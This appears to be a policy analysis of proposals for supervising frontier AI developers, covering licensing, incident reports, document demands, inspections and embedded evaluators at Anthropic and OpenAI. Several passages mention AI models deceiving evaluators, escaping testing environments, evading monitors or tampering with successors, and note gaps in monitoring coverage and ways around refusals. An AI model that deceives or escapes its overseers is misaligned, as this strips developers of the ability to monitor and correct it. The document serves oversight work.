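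A high-concern system could need four permits: one for the hardware, one for training, one for possessing the model weights and one for deployment. A developer that substantially changed its hardware, model or group of users would have to apply again. Much of this paperwork would concern small changes, because developers update their models constantly. The bill offers a form of less than two pages for specialized systems such as self-driving cars and weather forecasting. Mowshowitz objected that the bill's examples also included image generators, which he thought could be dangerous, and that eligibility for the form should depend on what a system can do as well as what it is for.

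A panel of three randomly chosen officials would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical experts. The panel would score the applicant on factors such as its theory of how the model's abilities would develop, its safeguards against the model escaping during training and, for deployment, its evidence that the model was "robustly aligned," or reliably did what its developers intended. An applicant could appeal first to a board, which could reconsider the case from the beginning, and then to the courts.

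The bill supplies the deadline and the appeals that the Blumenthal–Hawley framework lacks, but it sets no passing score. Mowshowitz worried that a company might spend a fortune on a system without knowing whether it would be allowed to deploy it. The score would also depend partly on the applicant's reputation, which could let officials favor established companies or punish a critic of the administration. He also disliked the appeals. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because the worst mistake is to convict an innocent person, but he argued that the worst mistake in licensing would be to approve a dangerous model. Without appeals, however, a company would have no remedy if officials showed the favoritism he feared.

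The penalties also need revision because, as Mowshowitz noticed, a developer that expected a refusal would be better off not applying. Training a system after a refusal would be a felony, with 10 to 25 years in prison, but using or improving one without ever applying would be a misdemeanor, with six months to a year.

Open models would be hard to license under any version of these rules. The bill requires officials to weigh the benefits of open development as well as the risks, and forbids automatic decisions. But Mowshowitz thinks a high-concern model with downloadable weights would fail most of the deployment criteria, because its developer cannot trace, monitor or shut down the copies.

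The group's 2025 version was narrower. A permit for deployment would depend on a report from independent auditors (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A new Frontier AI Administration would review the report and could add its own requirements. Developers that spent less than $1 billion on training would be exempt.

### ControlAI's licenses and prohibitions

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, goes further in its brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, into an independent agency that would issue three kinds of license. Developers would need a training license for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in *Certified Safe*. Data centers and cloud providers would need a compute license if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. Companies that built products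 on a licensed model would need an application license, for which they would declare the purpose and sector.

The compute threshold for data centers is very low compared with the training threshold. A data center at the limit would need more than three years (10^8 seconds) to perform 10^25 operations. The low limit would make it harder to split a training run among many small data centers, but it would also apply to operators that could not train a covered model on their own. The application license would add many more companies, most of which have never trained a frontier model. Under ControlAI's proposal, the agency would automatically approve an application that was substantially similar to an existing one and involved no significant upgrade in capabilities. Without that rule, the agency could spend most of its time on ordinary software.

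Some capabilities would be illegal even below the thresholds. No AI system would be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape from its designated environment, or improve or develop other AI systems. Officials enforcing a ban don't have to weigh benefits against risks, but they still need to know when a developer has broken it. There is no standard test of whether a system surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The rule against AI improving other AI could, if read literally, cover a model that only wrote practice questions for another.

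### Granting a license without an agreed test of safety

Guha and colleagues write in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (quoted by Salvador) that licensing requires officials to develop "criteria for granting and revoking" permission, often in advance. In older industries, these criteria can be very precise. The FAA, for example, limits the risk from a commercial space launch to 0.0001 expected casualties, or one for every 10,000 launches. Engineers can estimate that number because they understand debris, toxic gases and explosions. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate a similar number for most risks from an AI model.

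Tests provide some evidence that a model is safe, but a model that fails to help with a weapon in a test may still help a more skilled user, or one with better tools. Models have also deceived their evaluators in some experiments. A list of requirements covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and two safeguards that each work alone may fail when used together. With such limited evidence, an agency might refuse nearly everyone, or it might approve any company whose paperwork is in order and give the public false confidence.

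The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They doubt that testing a model alone can establish whether it is safe, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. Licensing each deployment, as *Certified Safe* proposes, would partly answer this objection, because officials would examine the users and safeguards along with the model. It would not help with a stolen or downloadable model, which can be used in settings officials have not examined.

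The main reply borrows the safety case from safety engineering. The developer makes a structured argument that its system is acceptably safe, and the regulator looks for flaws. Engineers already write such arguments for aircraft, submarines and railways in a standard notation that resembles a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Cobalt's main claim might be that its chatbot will not help a novice make a biological weapon. The smaller claims might be that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, that its filters stop requests for the rest, and that users can't remove the filters, with test results for each. The regulator would not need one test that settled everything, but it would refuse the license if Cobalt could not support a claim.

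Clymer and colleagues, whose work on safety cases Salvador draws on, propose assigning a probability to each claim and combining the probabilities. If an argument requires 20 independent claims to be true, and each is 99 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. Backup safeguards reduce the risk. If two independent filters each miss 5 percent of dangerous requests, together they miss only 0.25 percent. But if the same trick defeats both, the second filter adds no protection against it. The probabilities also come from experts, who may be guessing.

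A safety case determines who loses when the evidence is poor, but it doesn't establish how much evidence is enough. Two conscientious officials could read the same argument and reach opposite decisions, and an agency with weak tests would still have to choose how strict to be. The objection is therefore strong against a license that certifies a model as safe. It is weaker against a development license based on security, because an inspector can check who has access to the weights and how the company protects them. However, Salvador cites research by RAND, a policy institute, suggesting that even heavy spending on security might not stop a determined state from stealing the weights.

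Legislators have mostly chosen tools other than licensing developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, as the laws in California, New York and Illinois do. The FRONTIER Act would license private evaluators rather than developers. Representative Trahan's office says the evaluators would assess whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," but someone would still have to decide what level is acceptable.

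## Registration, reports and document demands

A regulator that doesn't license developers still has to find out what they are doing. It can require companies to file routine documents on a schedule, require them to report certain events soon after they happen, or demand records whenever it wants them. Bank regulators use all three methods. Banks file financial reports every quarter, notify their regulator of a serious computer breach, and hand over loan files when an examiner asks. The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on the first two methods. Section 4 contains most of its filing duties and gives officials very little power to ask follow-up questions.

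### The disclosure statement

Under the Act, a large developer such as Birch, the invented retailer, "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary. The duty would begin a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualified as large, whichever came later. The statement would cover the company rather than its models, giving its business names, offices, contact people and main owners. A private company would list everyone who has owned at least 5 percent of it at any time in the past five years, while a publicly traded one would list only an owner of at least half. The company would renew the statement at least once a year and pay a fee toward the program's cost.

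Despite the prohibition, the statement is a registration rather than a license, because the Act gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a complete statement or revoking one later. The statement doesn't cover a model's abilities or safeguards, so officials couldn't use it to assess either. A developer with very poor security could start training the day after filing.

A developer that operates without a statement, files false information or pays the fee late would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Cobalt, the invented chatbot company, takes in about $4.7 billion a year, so a court order would be a bigger threat to it than the fine. The U.S. Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce any part of section 4, and a judge could presumably order an unregistered company to stop work on its models until it registers.

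The Under Secretary would publish a list of the developers that had filed, which Rep. Trahan's office calls a public registry. The Act keeps contact details off the list but doesn't specify whether the public would see who owns each developer.

### Safety frameworks and scheduled reports

Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, their written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. In the framework, the company would explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous, whether to release the model or use it internally, and how to protect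 the model's weights. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements by regulation.

A company would have to follow its own framework. Suppose Birch writes that it will test whether each model can help with biological weapons before employees use it, and then skips a test to meet a deadline. It would have broken federal law and could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The same rule gives companies a reason to promise less. A vague promise such as "We will conduct appropriate testing" is hard to break, and the minimum requirements will prevent such wording only if they are specific.

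Every year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had substantially complied with the framework. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The auditor would also assess the company's internal controls, but wouldn't have to judge the quality of the framework itself. Birch's framework must cover how Birch uses a third party to assess whether its precautions work, but the Act doesn't require that party to be licensed or to report to the government. Only very large developers would need a licensed private evaluator, which would send its judgment of their precautions directly to the Under Secretary.

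Every frontier developer, including Aster, the invented lab with almost no revenue, must publish a report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk, and how far outsiders took part in those assessments. A company that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons may postpone publication, but it must send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of deployment. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a similar report under SB 53, so companies that already comply with that law would have little extra to write.

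A large developer would also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months unless the two agreed on another schedule. This could be the government's best routine source on models that the public can't yet use. However, the Act requires only "a summary of an assessment" and doesn't mention test results, so a company could describe months of work in a few reassuring paragraphs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a more specific filing in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Developers would report every quarter, and after any material change, on how far they had automated their AI research and development.

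### Reports after an incident

The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk (deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count)

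Only the second requires that anyone has been harmed. Frontier developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. Suppose a Cobalt engineer notices odd network traffic on Monday, and at noon on Wednesday finds logs showing that an outsider has copied a model's weights. The report would be due at noon on Saturday. If the engineer had taken another week to read the logs, the report would have been due a week later.

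The report only has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, though the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. Three days is a reasonable deadline for a report this short, since a company can usually tell that someone has stolen its weights long before it knows how, and it can amend the report afterwards.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. But the 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so a lawyer could argue that a developer that has told law enforcement doesn't have to tell the Under Secretary at all. The AI office might then hear about stolen models but not about incidents that put lives at imminent risk. Congress could fix this by stating that both duties apply.

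Other drafts allowed more time. The June 2026 discussion draft gave developers 15 days. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act that month. It would give developers seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most serious incidents. Moran's bill also covers the discovery of a dangerous capability, even if nothing has gone wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a discovery would not be an incident, and Birch might not tell the government about it until its next quarterly summary.

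A reporting deadline is of little use if companies can't tell which events they must report. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control." In the press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, described a recent case in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Yet a developer that shut down an escaped model within ten minutes might say it had never lost control. Even if it reported the escape, the report would be confidential.

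The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised the problem of definitions in its critique of OpenAI's June framework, which also uses the phrase "critical safety incident." In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. The FRONTIER Act's list is a better start than an undefined phrase, but none of the regulations the Act requires would define loss of control.

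Incidents may go unreported when the duty to report them is unclear. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which hosts code for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may partly explain this.

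Employees could report what their company did not, because the FRONTIER Act's confidential channel is open to the public. But the Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports and could ignore everyone else's. FPF noted that the June draft protected whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act does not, so employees could risk being fired for making a report.

### Information on demand

A developer that fails to report an incident could owe up to $1 million a day, but only if someone notices the failure. If Birch decides that an escape was not a loss of control, it files nothing, and the Under Secretary has no reason to ask about it. A supervisor with the power to demand documents could ask for Birch's records even when Birch has reported nothing.

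A subpoena is the best-known form of this power. An agency orders a company to produce records or answer questions, and if the company refuses, the agency can ask a court to enforce the order. Since 1914, the Federal Trade Commission has also been able to make companies answer written questions, even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary neither power.

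It does provide some substitutes, mostly for very large developers. Suppose Cobalt's quarterly summary describes the risk from an internal coding agent as low, and an official doubts it. The Under Secretary could require a new assessment at any time, then ask for the private evaluator's full report and supporting materials. If Birch made the same claim, the official could request only the annual audit report. The Under Secretary could change what incident reports must contain, but a regulation takes months and applies to every developer. The Attorney General could sue Birch and get documents through the court, but would need to suspect a violation first. For companies in the lower tiers, the government would again be investigating after something had gone wrong.

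Among the other proposals, Moran's bill, as PYMNTS describes it, relies on reports that developers file after a discovery or an incident. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 Senate bill comes closest to a real document demand. Developers would have to give the Energy Department, on request, the materials needed to test a model, which could include code and weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the tests would cover loss of control and "scheming behavior," among other dangers. But because the demand serves the testing program, it might not cover an email in which an executive overruled the safety team. ARI would let the government order an examination by an accredited private verifier if the government had cause for concern.

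Officials could also get records from companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power. S. 5616, as Romney introduced it in the U.S. Congress in 2024, placed advanced chips and rented computing power under the same oversight section as frontier models. These records could alert officials to a lab like Aster, which would not have to register under the FRONTIER Act.

A supervisor's need for the power to demand documents depends on how specific its rules are. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure," from a rule that prescribes a particular test. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having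 regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up the government's expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific as everyone learned more.

In proposing this plan, Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest and that regulators have limited access to information. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, a more rules-heavy approach might be better.

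The FRONTIER Act adopts the first part of this plan more fully than the second, since it lets large developers decide most of what goes into their own frameworks but provides close oversight only at the top tier. A regulator can check compliance with a specific rule from a form, such as one reporting the score on a required test, but to check whether a company is "safe and secure" it needs records of how the company made its decisions, including records the company would prefer not to share. A law built on principles therefore needs a power to demand documents more than a law built on detailed rules does.

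Companies could reasonably object that officials might use the power to demand documents to search for embarrassing material or punish a critic of the administration. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting demands to catastrophic risk, requiring written reasons and letting a company challenge a demand in court before complying. A small office might also receive more documents than it could read, which is why Schuett and colleagues emphasize expertise so strongly.

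### Who would see the documents

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, different readers would get different versions of a company's filings. State attorneys general would receive incident reports and quarterly summaries only if they opted in.

| Document | Public | State attorneys general who opt in | Under Secretary | U.S. Attorney General |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure statement | Name on a list, perhaps more | Not specified | Full statement | Not specified |
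| Safety framework and release report | Redacted version | Public version | Full version | Public version |
| Annual audit report | Summary and redacted version | Redacted version | Redacted version under one clause, full under another | Redacted version |
| Incident report | Nothing | Report | Report | Not specified |
| Quarterly summary on internal use | Nothing | Summary | Summary | Not specified |

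The Act is inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary gets the full audit report. Its audit clause lets the Under Secretary and the U.S. Attorney General see the report on request, but only with the company's redactions. A separate clause requires a developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form, which seems to include the audit. The Attorney General would still get only the redacted version, even though that office would have to prove a violation in court. Both officials could request the full text of the private evaluators' reports on very large developers.

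A developer may redact a publication to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity or methods of preventing risk, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redaction and keep the redacted text for at least five years. If officials think a developer has redacted too much of an evaluator's report, they can have the Under Secretary review the redactions within 30 days. Section 4 has no such procedure for frameworks, release reports or audits.

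The opposite worry is that officials will reveal too much. An incident report might describe a weakness that the company hasn't yet fixed, and a quarterly summary might show a competitor or a foreign spy what an unreleased model can do. Any state's attorney general could opt in to receiving copies, and each additional office that holds them increases the risk of a leak. The Act requires the Under Secretary to protect these reports from unauthorized access and limit them to staff with a specific need to know. It allows, but doesn't require, regulations on sending them securely to the states.

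The Act exempts the evaluators' reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets anyone request government records, but it has no similar exemption for section 4 filings. To withhold those filings, the department would have to rely on the Freedom of Information Act's general exemptions, including the one for trade secrets and confidential business information. A state's copy might be subject to that state's own records law. Congress could extend the Act's exemption to incident reports and quarterly summaries, and require states to keep them equally confidential.

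Confidentiality would keep outsiders from easily telling whether the supervisor was doing its job. Starting in 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president an annual report with anonymized, combined information on the incidents the office had reviewed. ARI similarly proposes confidential filings and a published annual summary. With so few companies at the frontier, a summary detailed enough to be useful might reveal which company it described.

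The objection about leaks is weak against the disclosure statement, which contains few secrets, and against frameworks and release reports, which companies would publish anyway. It is stronger against incident reports and quarterly summaries, and strongest against a broad power to demand documents, which could bring a developer's most sensitive records into government files. But officials would not always need copies. The Act already lets a large developer restrict its auditor's note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the company's premises, and Congress could apply similar limits to government staff.

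## On-site inspection and access to models and staff

A developer's filings contain what its staff chose to report. An inspector who visits the company can check the filings against its computers and staff. Suppose Cobalt, the invented chatbot company, reports that its monitoring software watches everything its internal AI agents do. An inspector could ask how many agent sessions Cobalt's computers ran on a given day and how many of those the monitor read. If the answers were 2 million and 1.7 million, the monitor missed 15 percent of the sessions. That wouldn't mean Cobalt had lied, because the people who wrote the report may not have known that another team was running agents where the monitor didn't reach.

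### What an inspector would examine

| Subject | What a filing might state | What an inspector could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security of the weights | Only authorized staff can reach them | Which accounts have access, who has used them, and whether a test account can copy the file out |
| Training runs | Staff tested the model at planned points | Saved versions of the model, the tasks it earned rewards for, and warnings that managers overrode |
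| Evaluation logs | The model did not help with weapons | Every attempt, including any that the report left out |
| Internal deployments | Monitors cover the company's agents | Which agents are running and what they have permission to do |
| Staff | A senior employee is responsible for safety | Whether that person can stop a launch, and whether colleagues agree with the written account |

Evaluation logs matter because a summary can leave out how hard the testers tried. Suppose a model gives useful help with a weapon 5 percent of the time it is asked a certain question. A tester who asks once has a 5 percent chance of seeing that help, while one who asks 50 times has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95^50) if the attempts are independent. Both could truthfully report that they had tested for the risk.

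Outside evaluators have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model might start running without permission inside the company, or tamper with its successor, long before customers see it. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to a warning, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded work, but the point about procedures applies whoever does the inspecting.

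An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for detecting misbehavior by its internal models and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

### Access to answers, internals and the company

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three main levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor train the model further and inspect its internals, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Outside-the-box access covers the code, training data, internal test results and details of deployment. In practice, an auditor also needs to talk to staff who can explain these materials.

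If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, an auditor with black-box access can rephrase the question, and a single useful answer proves that the danger exists. If every attempt fails, the auditor learns much less, because the model may be unable to answer, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may be blocking the answer.

White-box access helps an auditor tell whether a model fails to answer a question because it lacks the knowledge or because of a filter or refusal training. The auditor can run the model without the filter, then train it on a few examples of answering such questions to see whether the knowledge is there. A thief who stole the weights could do the same, so this is a better test of the harm theft could cause. The auditor can also calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and use this to find ways around the refusals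 much faster than by guessing. It is harder to work out a model's intentions from its activations, and researchers don't yet have a reliable method.

None of this shows how the company behaves. With outside-the-box access, the auditor might discover that some business customers get the model without the filter, or that an engineer reported a way around it in March and nobody fixed it. The auditor can also use such discoveries to decide which tests to run next.

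Deeper access creates a security risk, because every person who can reach the weights is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. Casper and colleagues suggest several protections, including having auditors work in a secure environment at the developer's site. This would largely protect the weights, since an inspector can test them without taking a copy. It would protect trade secrets less, because an inspector can remember them, so a supervisor would also need confidentiality rules and limits on its staff's later jobs.

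### From international inspectors to resident ones

Six days after the Senate hearing of May 2023, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. They suggested that companies could begin by adopting some of the requirements voluntarily, and that individual countries could impose them later.

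Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency enter under agreements with governments, and much of their work is accounting for nuclear material. AI inspectors would find theft harder to detect, because someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original. But a national supervisor could start work without a treaty.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators could work permanently in developers' offices. A regulator there every day might hear over lunch about a rushed test that would appear in a quarterly summary only weeks later, if at all.

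The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it expanded the program to at least two inspectors per plant. Under the commission's long-standing rule, the plant provides free office space and gives inspectors the same immediate access as a regular employee. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors watch tests, read logs and follow up on problems, but they don't run the plant. The commission rotates them because they can grow too close to the people they oversee.

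AI developers are comparable to nuclear power plants in that their safety depends on decisions employees make every day. But a nuclear inspector can check a pump or a valve against detailed technical limits, while an AI inspector would often have only the company's own safety framework to go by. An AI inspector would also need to be based near the researchers, who may work hundreds of miles from the data center that trains their model.

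### What the bills in Congress would allow

The access clauses in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, give access to private parties. Section 4 gives a large developer's outside auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems it needs, and section 5 gives similar access to the licensed private evaluators of very large developers. Section 4 gives government officials no right to enter a developer's premises, and the access clause in section 5 doesn't mention them. Evaluators would have to describe any material limit on their access in their reports, which would go to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. If Cobalt kept an evaluator out of a data center, the Under Secretary would learn of it from the report, but those clauses wouldn't allow an official to inspect the site.

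Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 Senate bill could give the Energy Department white-box access without a visit, because developers might have to hand over a model's weights for testing. But that duty doesn't give officials the right to enter an office or question employees there. Representative Moran's incident-reporting bill doesn't rely on visits either.

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework included audits of companies seeking licenses but didn't specify whether auditors could visit the companies. *Certified Safe* would require developers to admit inspectors after a model's release.

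Congress could close much of the gap by giving the Under Secretary's staff the access that section 5 already gives private evaluators. That would put government employees inside a private business, so the law would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

### The constitutional limit on inspections

In 1975, a federal workplace safety inspector asked to look around the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company; the agency's selection process had picked it. The owner asked for a warrant, and the inspector didn't have one. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the owner could refuse entry, even though Congress had authorized such inspections.

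However, the Court made this kind of warrant fairly easy to get. The agency doesn't need to suspect a violation if it can show a judge that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as inspecting every firm of a certain type in turn. A judge can also issue the warrant without notifying the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

Closely regulated industries are an exception, because their owners have less reason to expect privacy from the government. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on vehicle dismantlers, and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Court upheld the law and set out three conditions for warrantless inspections:

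- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspecting without a warrant is necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law is an adequate substitute for a warrant, which means that it tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court read the exception narrowly. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck it down because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. The majority also noted that the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard. Hotels needed licenses and followed many rules, but the majority did not add them to the list because nothing about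 running one posed a clear and significant risk to the public.

The government could argue that frontier AI poses such a risk. But the industry has almost no history of federal regulation, and a court might be unwilling to extend the exception to a fifth industry. A statute that depended on the exception could lose its inspection power in the first lawsuit.

A safer statute would rely on warrants. It could require the supervisor to inspect every very large developer each quarter, and again after specified events such as the theft of model weights. Mining law similarly requires at least four inspections a year for underground mines. If Cobalt turned an inspector away, the agency would show a judge the schedule and get a warrant, and Cobalt would owe a penalty only if it defied the judge. Letting Cobalt challenge demands for records in court before complying would meet the objection in *Patel*,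 and the statute could forbid it to delete anything in the meantime. Courts already allow entry without a warrant in emergencies, when waiting could lead to deaths or let someone destroy evidence. The main disadvantage is the delay when a company refuses, which seems acceptable for a power that would survive in court.

Resident inspectors fit this scheme less easily, because a warrant authorizes a particular inspection, not a permanent presence. Nuclear plants must give inspectors access as a condition of their licenses, but the FRONTIER Act does not license developers. Congress could make access a condition of registration instead, but a company could argue that it was being forced to give up a constitutional right in order to stay in business. Voluntary consent avoids this problem, and in late 2026 two developers agreed to let outsiders in.

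### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

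*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team at Anthropic has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

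METR had less access in earlier reviews. For a 2025 review, it received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing.

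The right to redact mattered much more in a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

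Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the published report would have had little basis for that judgment.

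The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

Legislators have faced the same limit. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined. His letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asked for it again, in confidence, by December 11. Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for keeping evidence from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping it from officials bound to confidentiality. A supervisor with a legal right of access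 could insist on seeing such evidence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about revocation is hard to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners after a critical report, but Anthropic could end METR's access with some damage to its own reputation. Staffing is also a serious problem, since the November study needed two and a half full-time people for one question at one company. A supervisor that kept the same number at each of ten developers would need 25 people with rare skills, and they would still have little time for security, weapons tests or internal monitoring.

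### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations that would work within agreed limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four organizations, makes the same point about its own work in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

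The scopes below come from the assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and from OpenAI's descriptions as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
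| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing monitors missed | METR sets priorities within that run; a second study, of the monitors, is preliminarily agreed |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

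OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. The rule for interviews is stricter, as Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that colleagues skipped a test, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing this. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it makes interviews less useful, and they are the source hardest to replace with documents.

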